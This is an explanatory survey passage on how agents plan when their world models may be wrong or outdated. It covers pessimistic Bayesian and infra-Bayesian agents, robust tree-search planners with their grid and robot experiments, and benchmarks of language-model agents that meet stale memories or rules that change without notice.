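The agent has a countable set of world models and a probability for each, which it updates as it observes the world. At every step, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$. It then finds the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of those models.

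The robot can cross a bridge or take a ring road worth 0.88. It assigns 70% probability to its old traffic model, in which the bridge is worth 0.94, and 20% to a model with more jams, in which the bridge is worth 0.82. The remaining 10% goes to a model in which the bridge is closed. If $\beta$ is 0.6, the robot considers only the old model and plans to cross the bridge. If $\beta$ is 0.8, it also considers the model with more jams and plans to take the ring road.

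To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, the agent randomly draws one world model and one guess at the mentor's policy, each according to its probability. It then calculates how much reward that policy would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.8 and the robot knows that its mentor would cross the bridge. It draws the old traffic model 70% of the time, in which case the mentor's plan looks better by 0.06. If the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, it is below 0.06 in 3% of cases. The robot therefore asks at about 2% of steps.

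Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened, such as the robot driving into the river. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent's models include one that matches the true world until the event happens, after which every reward is zero.
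2. Before the event, this model and the true one make identical predictions, so no observation can make either more likely relative to the other.
3. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps the gloomy model in its worst-case set.
4. Any plan that immediately causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or, if all plans are worth zero, defers to the mentor.

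The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w},$$

where $w$ is the initial probability of the true model and $c_E$ is the initial probability of the gloomy model divided by $w$. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. But the required $\beta$ can be extreme. With $w$ at one in a million and $c_E$ at 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be one in ten billion. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true model becomes more probable. If $w$ rises to a half, a $\beta$ of 0.99995 is enough.

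The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

These guarantees assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's true policy is among those the agent considers possible, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive amount. For the safety result, the models must also include every world that a computer could simulate within certain limits of time and memory, and a computer must be able to recognise the event within related limits. The performance results describe only the long run, and computing the agent's policy is infeasible except with very simple sets of models. The world can change over time as long as one of the models describes how it changes.

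### When none of the hypotheses is true

Infra-Bayesianism drops the assumption that the agent can describe the true world completely. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, introduced it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They argue that an agent can only use hypotheses it can compute, and that an exact description of the world is too complex for it because the world contains the agent itself and perhaps other, more complex agents. Bayes' rule can then shift probability between hypotheses without ever reaching a good one. But the world may still have simple properties that the agent can learn, so a hypothesis should be able to state those and leave the rest open.

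*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) uses a coin example to show how Bayesian learning can fail however much data the agent gets. The agent assumes that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. In fact, the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After the eight tails, the agent puts the probability of tails at 65%, just before 16 heads in a row. After those, it puts the probability of heads at 67%, just before 32 tails.

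A commenter on the article questions whether a learner always needs to simulate the world, since one well-chosen question can sometimes distinguish two hypotheses even if both are too hard to compute in general. One reply is that such cases are contrived, and that a learnable set of hypotheses is extremely unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, such as all those in which every second coin toss lands heads. The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set and judges each policy by its lowest expected reward across them. It can still assign ordinary probabilities to different hypotheses. In Appel and Kosoy (2025), *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a household robot might use fixed probabilities for how objects move but only a set of distributions for what people do.

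The distribution can change to any other in the set in every round, and the change may depend on everything that has happened so far. Demand can therefore drift freely as long as its distribution stays within the set. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best reward that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. In some classes of problems, including one with linear relationships between actions and outcomes, total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. The guaranteed reward is a modest target, since it may be far below what an agent could earn in the actual world. But trying to match the best action in hindsight can be hopeless, because regret against that target grows exponentially with the length of the task in some sequential problems.

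These results didn't come with fast algorithms. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives one, with regret of about $\sqrt T$, for a case where the average outcome obeys linear constraints that the agent learns from what it observes. Several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so fast methods for much broader problems are unlikely.

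In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on a choice between two options. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying option sometimes also gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considers both a safe and a risky world possible but assigns them no probabilities. The Bayesian agents in the table start with a probability that the world is risky and choose whichever option looks better on average.

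| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent that wrongly expects safety resembles an agent with a stale model, since its belief may have been right before the world became dangerous. Based on the medians, the infra-Bayesian agent is the better choice if the chance of such a change is above about 6%. In the safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret is about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent, because it keeps choosing the option with the lower reward. A Bayesian agent with the right probability does just as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in the risky setting, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage comes from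 not relying on a bad estimate.

### Why plan for the worst case?

The standard foundation for the rule is *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989), which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising the worst expected utility over a set of probability distributions. One condition is that if two gambles are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either. Another is that mixing each of two gambles with the same sure payment doesn't change which is better.

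*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces the idea with a classic example of two urns. One contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other an unknown mixture. Suppose correctly guessing the colour of a drawn ball wins 100. Many people would pay 45 to bet on the known urn but not on either colour from the unknown one. A set of probabilities can explain this, but a single probability can't, because red and black can't both have a probability below 45%. If the share of red is between 30% and 70%, a bet on either colour is worth only 30 in the worst case. Tossing a coin to pick the colour gives an expected 50 whatever the mixture, which is why the condition about coin tosses makes sense.

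The theorem doesn't determine which distributions belong in the set, and someone who rejects its conditions has no reason to accept the rule. For an agent with an outdated model, a better argument is that the rule gives the highest guaranteed expected reward, provided the set contains the true distribution.

### Can one absurd model decide everything?

Suppose the robot adds a model in which a meteor destroys nearly everything. In that model the ring road is worth 1 and the bridge 0, whereas in the ordinary model they are worth 88 and 94. The meteor is the worst case for both routes, so the robot compares 1 with 0 and takes the ring road. It gives up 6 in the ordinary model to gain 1 in a model that is almost certainly false.

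Assigning the meteor an ordinary probability solves this. If that probability is 5%, the bridge is worth 89.3 on average and the ring road 83.65, so the robot crosses the bridge. Cohen and Hutter's agent instead ignores the least probable models, and Lanzani's penalises distributions far from its own models.

Each of these remedies removes some protection. Cohen and Hutter's safety result relies on a model that looks just as absurd, in which the world works normally until some event and then never gives a reward again. Lowering $\beta$ to exclude the meteor model may also exclude the model that keeps the robot out of the river. The designers can't tell from the observations so far which strange model deserves attention, so they have to decide when they set the initial probabilities and $\beta$.

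### Can the agent stick to its own plan?

Worst-case choices can become inconsistent over time. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which an agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In the Copy world, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the Reverse world, after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and after tails it earns 0.5 whatever it says.

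| Plan | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best plan is to always say "tails". But once the coin has come up heads, each answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

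Infra-Bayesian updating fixes this by keeping track of what the plan would have earned if the coin had come up tails. Weighted by the 50% chance of tails, that reward is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse. When these amounts are included, saying "tails" after heads again guarantees 0.5, while saying "heads" guarantees only 0.25. This requires extra bookkeeping and makes the agent's choice depend on rewards it can no longer receive. Rectangular sets also avoid the inconsistency, by allowing a separate worst case at each step, but they make long plans more pessimistic. Lanzani's main results don't address the problem because they assume an agent that considers only the current decision.

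### Is doing nothing safe?

Holding back is a good fallback when its result is known and acceptable. In another of Gelb's examples, an opponent picks one of two yes-or-no questions and offers the agent a bet on the answer, which wins 1.1 or loses 1. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so the bet would be favourable if the opponent chose the question at random. Instead, the opponent predicts the agent's answers and picks a question the agent will get wrong whenever there is one. The agent then wins only a quarter of the time and loses 0.475 per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian agent allows for any way of picking the question and finds that every bet loses money on average in the worst case, so it refuses to play, which costs nothing.

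The newspaper vendor has no such option. If it orders no papers because its forecast may be out of date, it misses about 100 sales a day at a cost of 9 each, or about 900 a day. Trusting the old forecast costs 236 a day, even after mean demand has risen to 160.

Doing nothing can also become more dangerous over time. Suppose a refrigerated truck carries food worth 100 that loses 10 in value each day. Leaving now with an old map gives at least a 60% chance of arriving, so the expected value is at least 60. Waiting for a new map makes arrival certain, but is worthwhile only if it comes within four days. The worst-case rule chooses correctly if the model includes the spoilage. A stale model may omit it, for instance if the model dates from before the refrigeration failed. The agent should therefore treat waiting as an action whose predicted results may be out of date.

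Cohen and Hutter's safety result doesn't solve this problem. If the food will spoil whatever the agent does, every plan has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent hands control to the mentor. The theorem still holds if the food then spoils, because it covers only events that happen when the agent itself chooses the action.

### What if the mentor is out of date?

A mentor's knowledge goes out of date just as the agent's does. A dispatcher who last saw the road five days ago is as likely to be wrong about it as a five-day-old record. If the agent stores the dispatcher's answer with today's date, it will mistake an old fact for a new one. The agent should ask when the dispatcher last saw the road and use that date to decide whether the answer is worth having.

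Cohen and Hutter warn that if the world changes, an action the mentor once took may no longer be safe. Their agent handles this better than one that copies past actions, because it predicts the results of each action with its current models. But its performance is guaranteed only relative to the mentor's, so an outdated mentor weakens the guarantee. The agent also asks the mentor for help less often as it learns. This is harmless if its models include the ways the world may change. If they leave one out, the agent may have almost stopped asking by the time that change happens.

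## Simulations: cautious and ordinary planners in changing environments

Researchers can simulate a cautious planner and an ordinary one facing the same change and compare the results. Keehan and colleagues did this for newsvendors who each place a single order. Most experiments on planners that act over many steps use small grids in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole.

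### A worst case that widens with each step

Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed Risk-Averse Tree Search for agents that know how the world works now but not how it will change. A glider pilot, for example, may know the present air currents but not the ones ten minutes from now. Before each move, the planner does the following:

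1. It takes a snapshot of the world, meaning the transition probabilities and rewards that hold at this moment.
2. It assumes a limit $L_p$ on how far the probabilities for any state and action can move in one time step, in Wasserstein distance, and a similar limit $L_R$ for the expected reward. The true probabilities $k$ steps ahead then lie within $L_p k$ of the snapshot.
3. It builds a tree of everything that could happen over the next few steps, in which the agent's choices alternate with chance events.
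4. It works back from the ends of the tree. At each chance event it uses the worst probabilities and reward within the limits, and at each choice it takes the action with the best result.

The agent then makes one move, gets a new snapshot and starts again. It uses the same kind of minimax search as chess programs, with the changing world in place of the opponent. The calculation also resembles the robust Bellman equation, except that the set of possible probabilities grows with each step ahead.

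Lecarpentier and Rachelson give a formula for the worst case, so the planner doesn't have to search for it:

$$\hat p=(1-\lambda)\,p_0+\lambda\,p_{\text{worst}},\qquad \lambda=\min\left(1,\ \frac{L_p\,k}{W(p_{\text{worst}},p_0)}\right).$$

Here $p_0$ is the snapshot, $p_{\text{worst}}$ puts all the probability on the next state with the lowest value, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. The reward falls by $L_R k$.

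Suppose that, according to the snapshot, a move is certain to reach a cell worth 0.8, and a hole worth −1 lies two cells from that cell. If $L_p$ is 0.1 cells per step, the radius three steps ahead is 0.3, so $\lambda$ is 0.15. The planner assumes a 15% chance of falling, which lowers the move's value from 0.8 to 0.53. Six steps ahead, it assumes a 30% chance, and the same move is worth 0.26.

The formula doesn't always give the true worst case, because it sends all the shifted probability to the lowest-valued state even when that state is far away. Suppose the hole is five cells away, a cell worth 0 is one cell away, and the radius is 1. The formula moves 20% of the probability to the hole, which gives a value of 0.44, whereas moving all of it to the nearby cell would give 0. The planner is then less protected than it appears, although this matters less on a narrow path with holes right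 beside it.

Another simplification makes the planner more pessimistic. It limits how far the environment at each future step can differ from the snapshot, but not how much the environment can change from one future step to the next. The worst cases at different steps may therefore be inconsistent with each other, like the drone's headwind in both directions. Lecarpentier and Rachelson accept this because a consistent worst case is hard to compute.

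Even so, the cost grows exponentially. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and a search depth of $d$, one decision takes on the order of

$$|S|^{1.5}\,|A|\,\bigl(|S|\,|A|\bigr)^{d}$$

operations. In a grid with 16 cells and four actions, each additional step multiplies the work by 64. A planner that stops early has to guess the value of everything after that point, and discounting reduces the effect of a bad guess only slowly. At a discount factor of 0.9, up to 53% of the error is left after six steps.

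### The slippery bridge

In Lecarpentier and Rachelson's experiment, an agent starts in the middle of a grid and can cross a bridge to a goal on the left or on the right. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and falling into a hole gives -1. Each step multiplies later rewards by 0.9, so the goal on the right is worth more because it is nearer. At first every move works as intended. Later, an agent moving left or right may slide up or down instead, and the probability of each slide grows to 0.45. The researchers could make the agent slide on the left bridge, on the right bridge, or partly on both.

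The simulations compared three planners over 96 runs each. The ordinary planner acts as if the current snapshot of the world will hold forever, the cautious one uses Risk-Averse Tree Search, and the informed one is given the world's future changes in advance. Each cell in the table gives the average score, followed by the average over the worst 5% of runs.

| Bridge that turns slippery | Ordinary | Cautious | Informed |
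|---|---|---|---|
| Far (left) | 0.48 / −0.90 | −0.026 / −0.81 | 0.47 / −0.90 |
| Both, partly | −0.46 / −0.90 | −0.032 / −0.81 | −0.077 / −0.81 |
| Near (right) | −0.78 / −0.90 | 0.67 / 0.095 | 0.66 / −0.033 |

The ordinary planner always heads for the nearer goal, so it does well if that side stays firm and badly if it doesn't. It gets a new snapshot at every step, but the agent may already be standing on a slippery bridge when the snapshot shows it. The cautious planner always sets out for the farther goal. Compared with the ordinary planner, it does about 0.51 worse on average if the near bridge stays firm and 1.45 better if the near bridge turns slippery. If those are the only two possibilities, the cautious planner does better on average when the near bridge has more than a 26% chance of being the slippery one.

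The cautious planner has the best average over its worst 5% of runs, tying with the informed planner in one case, but its advantage is small in the first two rows. The penalty for a fall is 0.90 after one round of discounting and 0.81 after two, so in its worst runs the cautious agent apparently still fell into a hole, but one step later. It avoided most of the bad outcomes only when the near bridge turned slippery. The worst 5% of 96 runs is only about five runs. The informed planner should have the best average in every row, so its small shortfalls are probably due to chance.

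### When the snapshot is already old

The agent in this experiment gets a correct, up-to-date snapshot before every move, which an agent with a stale model doesn't. As with the newsvendor's old records, the periods since the last look add to the radius. If the snapshot is already $a$ periods old, the true probabilities at step $k$ of the plan lie within

$$L_p\,(a+k)$$

of it. This follows directly from the limit, but Lecarpentier and Rachelson didn't test a planner that uses it.

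The larger radius can easily make the planner useless. With a limit of 0.1 cells per step and a snapshot 20 periods old, the radius is 2.1 cells at the first step and 2.6 by the sixth. If both bridges have holes within two cells of the path, the planner assumes that the agent will fall whichever bridge it takes, so the worst case no longer helps it choose. An agent with an old snapshot therefore needs either a much tighter limit on how fast the world changes or a new snapshot.

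### Caution where the agent lacks recent experience

An agent that can't get a new snapshot may still be able to learn from its own steps. If a city's roads change, for instance, an ambulance service has to keep sending ambulances while it works out the new travel times. In *Act as You Learn*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed a planner for this situation, where the agent knows that the world has suddenly changed but not how.

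The planner is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which uses a model to simulate many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. The agent keeps its old model and trains a new one on what it sees. The new model is a Bayesian neural network, which can produce many slightly different predictions for the same action. Differences among these predictions show that the agent has too little data about that action, while a wide spread of outcomes within every prediction shows that the world itself is random.

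When the new model predicts an action's effects with about as much certainty as the old one did, and the world looks no more random than before, the planner simulates the action with the new model. Otherwise it assumes the action leads to the worst next state possible under the old model. This lets the agent be bold in places it has revisited and cautious elsewhere. But the agent assesses randomness over many states together, and in the experiments it was set to tolerate no increase. If the ground has become more slippery, it should therefore stay cautious even in places it knows well.

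Luo and colleagues tested this on three grids. In each, a step originally went as intended 70% of the time, and the researchers then changed that probability. The table compares the adaptive planner with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search and Risk-Averse Tree Search.

| Grid | Steps that now go as intended | Ordinary, old model | Risk-averse, old model | Adaptive | Ordinary, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
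| Cliff Walking | 40% | −0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Cliff Walking | 100% | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Frozen Lake | 40% | −0.89 | 0.23 | 0.43 | −0.88 |
| Frozen Lake | 90% | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Frozen Lake | 100% | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Bridge | 40% | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.64 | −0.70 |
| Bridge | 100% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

The benefit of caution was clearest in Cliff Walking. When the ground became more slippery, the ordinary planner scored more than a point lower with the old model than with the true one, and both cautious planners avoided that loss.

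The cautious planners also beat the ordinary planner in Frozen Lake at 40%, but there the ordinary planner did just as badly with the true model. No plan can have a higher average score than the best plan under the true model, so the search must have failed to find it. The cautious planners' advantage in that row therefore isn't evidence that they cope better with outdated models.

The rows at 100% show how much caution lowers scores when the world has become safer. An ordinary planner with the old model scored almost perfectly on two of the grids. Risk-Averse Tree Search with the old model scored zero, which on Frozen Lake means that it neither fell into a hole nor reached the goal. The adaptive planner recovered much of this loss on Frozen Lake and Cliff Walking but only a quarter of it on the bridge, where no route is entirely safe. Luo and colleagues also compared the adaptive planner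 with a cautious one that didn't learn, and found that learning helped mainly when the ground became less slippery, as the rule about randomness would suggest.

The adaptive planner beat Risk-Averse Tree Search in 16 of 18 settings, even when Risk-Averse Tree Search had the true probabilities. But in that comparison, Risk-Averse Tree Search could look only three steps ahead, because deeper searches took hours per decision. Its three-step searches took 20 to 25 seconds, while the adaptive planner took 4 to 7.

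The adaptive agent also needs repeated attempts. It starts training only after it has recorded 50 moves in the new world, and it can fall into holes while collecting them. An agent with only one chance to carry out its plan would gain little from this method except the initial caution.

### Caution where the model is known to be wrong

*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Robust Sparse Sampling, which doesn't learn during the task. It builds on an older method that draws, say, 50 possible next states for each action, estimates the value of each by looking further ahead in the same way, and averages those values.

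The robust version guards against any distribution within a total variation distance $\rho$ of the model, meaning that up to a share $\rho$ of the probability may have moved. If the worst possible outcome is a failure worth 0, then with $\rho=0.2$ and 50 samples, the planner counts the ten best outcomes as 0 and averages all 50. This takes barely longer than the ordinary average.

The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps the planner looks ahead. Shazman and colleagues prove that, with enough search, the plan can come as close as desired to the best worst-case plan. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and $\rho=0.1$, values can reach 100, and guaranteeing an error of at most 1 requires 110 steps of lookahead and about 90 billion samples per action. The grid experiments used three steps and 50 samples, so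 the guarantee doesn't cover them.

In those experiments, an agent crossed a larger frozen lake where each step had a 40% chance of going as intended. The agent's model was correct except in the cells next to holes, where it overstated this probability by $\rho$. The cautious planner assumed the worst case only in those cells. With the true model, the ordinary planner scored 0.249 on average.

| Error in the model, $\rho$ | Ordinary | Robust | Share of the loss recovered |
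|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.172 | 0.177 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.171 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 0.109 | 0.145 | 26% |
| 0.4 | 0.098 | 0.126 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.127 | 28% |
| 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.118 | 22% |

The averages come from 1,000 runs and have standard errors of about 0.01, so the difference in the first row could easily be chance. In the other rows caution clearly helped, but it made up for only about a fifth to two fifths of the loss caused by the wrong model, so correcting the model would have helped much more. The planner also had a great deal of help, because it was given the locations of the cells that the model described wrongly and the size of the error.

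In another test, a cart had to keep a pole upright. Random disturbances were much stronger than the model predicted in two narrow strips of the track, one on each side of the starting point. The ordinary planner did better when these disturbances were fairly weak and worse when they were strong, while the robust planner's score hardly changed. The distance measure may explain this. The researchers' formula gives a $\rho$ above 0.9 inside the strips at every disturbance level tested, so the robust planner treats entering a strip as almost certain failure however strong the disturbances really are.

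### When the hazard moves

Caution had a smaller drawback in Rostov and Kaisers's *Robust Online Planning with Imperfect Models*. They used ordinary and robust Monte Carlo tree search to plan an agent's route across a grid with pools of lava. The robust version simulates some futures, finds the worst transition probabilities within a Wasserstein distance of 0.2, and repeats these steps until the plan stops changing. Its route stays farther from the lava than the ordinary version's.

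When the model was accurate, the ordinary plan scored 0.698 and the robust plan 0.626. Rostov and Kaisers then moved part of the lava without updating the planners' model. The ordinary plan's score fell to 0.340, while the robust plan's stayed about the same, at 0.631. With these scores, the robust plan is better on average if the chance of such a change is above about 20%.

The ordinary plan lost about half its score, as one would expect if one of the two equally likely lava positions blocked its route. The robust route seems to have avoided both positions. It was planned to stay away from the lava in case the agent slipped, and that distance also helped when the lava moved.

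When the transition probabilities had small random errors, both plans scored 0.575 on average, but the standard deviation was 0.239 for the ordinary plan and 0.120 for the robust one. On a frozen lake with two goals, the robust plan scored less than 2% below the ordinary plan when the model was right, and slightly below it on average under random errors.

### Robots with biased models

Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, tested a cautious planner on robots as well as on grids' more realistic relatives, physics simulators. "Free energy" is a score that adds the expected loss to a penalty for departing from a reference pattern, such as one in which the robot ends up at its goal. The planner minimises the highest free energy over an ambiguity set, which contains every model within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence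 of the trained one. The radius can differ between states and actions. The probability of choosing action $u$ in state $x$ is proportional to

$$q(u\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(-c(u)-\eta(x,u)-\tilde c(x,u)\bigr),$$

where $q$ is the reference policy, $c$ is the cost of the action, $\eta$ is the radius and $\tilde c$ is the rest of the worst-case cost. The planner therefore tends to avoid actions whose effects it can't predict well.

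The robot was an 11-centimetre rover that had to drive around obstacles to a goal in a three-by-two-metre area. Shafiei and colleagues deliberately shifted the rover's recorded positions in the data they used to train its model. The model was therefore wrong from the start rather than outdated, but an outdated map or sensor calibration can cause a similar constant error.

In simulation, the robust planner reached the goal from every starting point. The same planner without an ambiguity set hit obstacles unless the direct path was clear. The robust planner also succeeded on a real rover, where computation took about 0.22 seconds. With a correct model, the planner succeeded even when the ambiguity set had a radius of zero, which supports the view that the model's bias had caused the crashes.

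Increasing the radius by 50% made the rover crash. The radius was smallest for actions that led towards the goal, so with a larger radius the planner gave most weight to staying where its model was reliable and less to avoiding the obstacle. The rover drove straight towards the goal and hit the obstacle.

The researchers also compared the robust planner with maximum diffusion, a method that encourages varied behaviour. With a planning horizon of two steps, maximum diffusion reached the goal from only some of the starting points, while the robust planner reached it from all of them. But with a suitable longer horizon and enough samples, maximum diffusion also succeeded every time, so part of the difference came from the settings.

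In a physics simulator, a four-legged robot had to walk forward for 1,000 steps. With the robust planner, the robot never entered one of the simulator's failure states in 30 runs. It entered one in 6% of runs with a radius of zero, 20% with maximum diffusion and 23% with another common planner. The robust planner also had the highest average reward. However, 6% of 30 runs is about two, so the experiment is weak evidence that the ambiguity set prevented failures.

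### Detecting surprises instead of hedging

The planners described so far prepare for errors before seeing them. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead looks for observations that don't fit the agent's world model. It measures surprise as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's belief about the current state after an observation and the model's earlier prediction of that state. In the simulated environments tested, surprise rose as more noise was added to the sensors.

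An agent with several sensors acts on the combination that gives the least surprise and ignores the rest. The researchers trained the agent with random sensors switched off, because a missing sensor would otherwise be surprising in itself. An agent with only one sensor can ignore a badly distorted observation and act on the model's prediction instead.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator and on simulated robots that had to avoid hazards. They blocked camera views, added glare and noise, and delayed sensor readings. In the driving simulator, as many as five sensors failed at once, but at least one always worked, and the agent kept earning high rewards by relying on those that did.

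The method favors the model over the observation, which makes sense if the sensor is at fault. For instance, a delayed camera image is outdated, while the model's prediction may be current. But the same response is dangerous if the model is outdated. If a bridge has closed and a delivery robot's camera shows a barrier that its model didn't predict, the robot might switch off the camera and drive on. Lanzani's agent instead treats a poor fit between its models and its observations as a reason to doubt the models.

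An agent could sometimes tell whether a sensor or its model is wrong by comparing its sensors with each other. If the camera shows a barrier but the radar and the laser scanner show an open road, the camera is probably wrong. If all three show a barrier, the agent should doubt the model. An agent that just chooses the least surprising combination of sensors skips this check because it assumes the model is right.

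### The designers choose the change

In most of these experiments, the same people designed the planner and the change it had to face. In the slippery bridge experiment, for example, Lecarpentier and Rachelson set $L_p$ to 1. If distances are in grid cells, even the worst slipping moves the outcome by less than two cells on average, so the planner's set covers it from the second step ahead. Robust Sparse Sampling had the exact size and location of the model's error, and the adaptive planner knew when the world had changed. The surprise method always had a working sensor to fall back on. Each design matched the protection well to the change, but an agent with an outdated model can't count on such a match.

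The lava experiment is a better test in this respect, because Rostov and Kaisers took both the grid and the change from an existing set of safety problems. The radius that made the rover crash and the planner that never crossed the firm ice also show what happens when the amount of caution doesn't suit the world.

Simulations can measure how much performance a cautious plan gives up if nothing has changed and how much loss it prevents after a particular change, but their designers decide how likely that change is. For a real agent, the likelihood has to come from records of how often its forecasts, prices or maps have been wrong, and by how much.

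## Tests of language-model agents given outdated information

The planners in those simulations calculate a worst case from an explicit set of possible worlds. Most language-model agents have no such set and choose their next action based on text, such as a user's messages, saved notes and earlier search results. Controlled tests measure how often these agents notice that some of this text is outdated, and whether they act on what they notice.

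### Changes that nobody states

*STALE* contains 400 scenarios in which a later conversation makes an earlier one out of date without saying so. For example, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later that they broke a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the agent should stop suggesting cycling routes. In other scenarios, both messages concern the same fact, as when a user who said they live in Seattle starts setting up utilities for a flat in Portland. *STALE* places both conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

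Each scenario comes with three questions, or probes, for 1,200 in total:

- **Recognition:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **False premise:** since the user cycles every day, can you write a bike maintenance plan?
- **Action:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

A language model judged the answers and agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the systems, averaged over both kinds of scenario.

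| System | Recognition | False premise | Action | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

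Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised a change when asked directly, but rejected a false premise only about a fifth of the time. The models tested date from 2024 to March 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Agents often answered wrongly even after finding the new information. LightMem, a system that stores notes and looks them up for the model, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the false-premise questions, but 99% of the answers in those cases were still wrong. The problem began when LightMem stored the new note. The old note was among the three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem flagged only 3.3% of these old notes for updating.

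*STALE* introduces CUPMem, a prototype that checks related notes as soon as new information arrives and marks each one as current, outdated or unknown. This greatly improved recognition and resistance to false premises. It helped less with action, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better without it.

Every scenario in *STALE* contains a change, so an agent that distrusted all its old notes could score well. Whether it would do better in practice depends on costs that the test doesn't measure. Suppose acting on an outdated fact costs 10 and looking it up costs 2, as with the freight quote. One agent notices 55% of changes and never looks up a fact that still holds. Another notices 90% but also looks up 20% of the facts that still hold. The first agent costs less on average if fewer than one in eight facts has changed.

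### Rules that drift without notice

An agent can also learn about a change from the results of its own actions. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 256 tasks with hidden rules. The agent sees cases from a field such as finance or healthcare, each described by several numbers, and picks one of four responses, from mild to strong. It can learn the rule by making up test cases and seeing how well each response would do. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. It stops using one of the numbers and uses a different one instead, and another number's effect reverses.

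Choosing at random scores 0% on average, and making the best choice every time scores 100%. Choices that are nearly as good as the best get partial credit. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67%, GPT-6 Sol 62% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 53%. The other five models scored between 8% and 38%.

Six models had learned enough before the change for it to lower their scores. Those scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch of cases after the change and were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level in the last two batches.

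When Wang and colleagues required agents to run tests before every batch, the average number of different test cases rose from 34 to 54, but the average score fell by 2 points. Repeating old tests may be more useful because it allows a direct comparison between the old rule and the new one. Models were more likely to identify what had changed in tasks where they repeated more of their earlier tests, though this is a correlation.

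In 36% of the tasks that Wang and colleagues could compare, the agent described the rule the same way before and after the change. Agents were better at noticing that a new number mattered than that a familiar one now had the opposite effect.

Keeping the results of all earlier cases in view raised scores by 9.4 points on average, and most models improved. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse, apparently because it ran far fewer tests and kept relying on results from before the change. The score doesn't penalize running tests, so it can't be used to judge how many were worth running.

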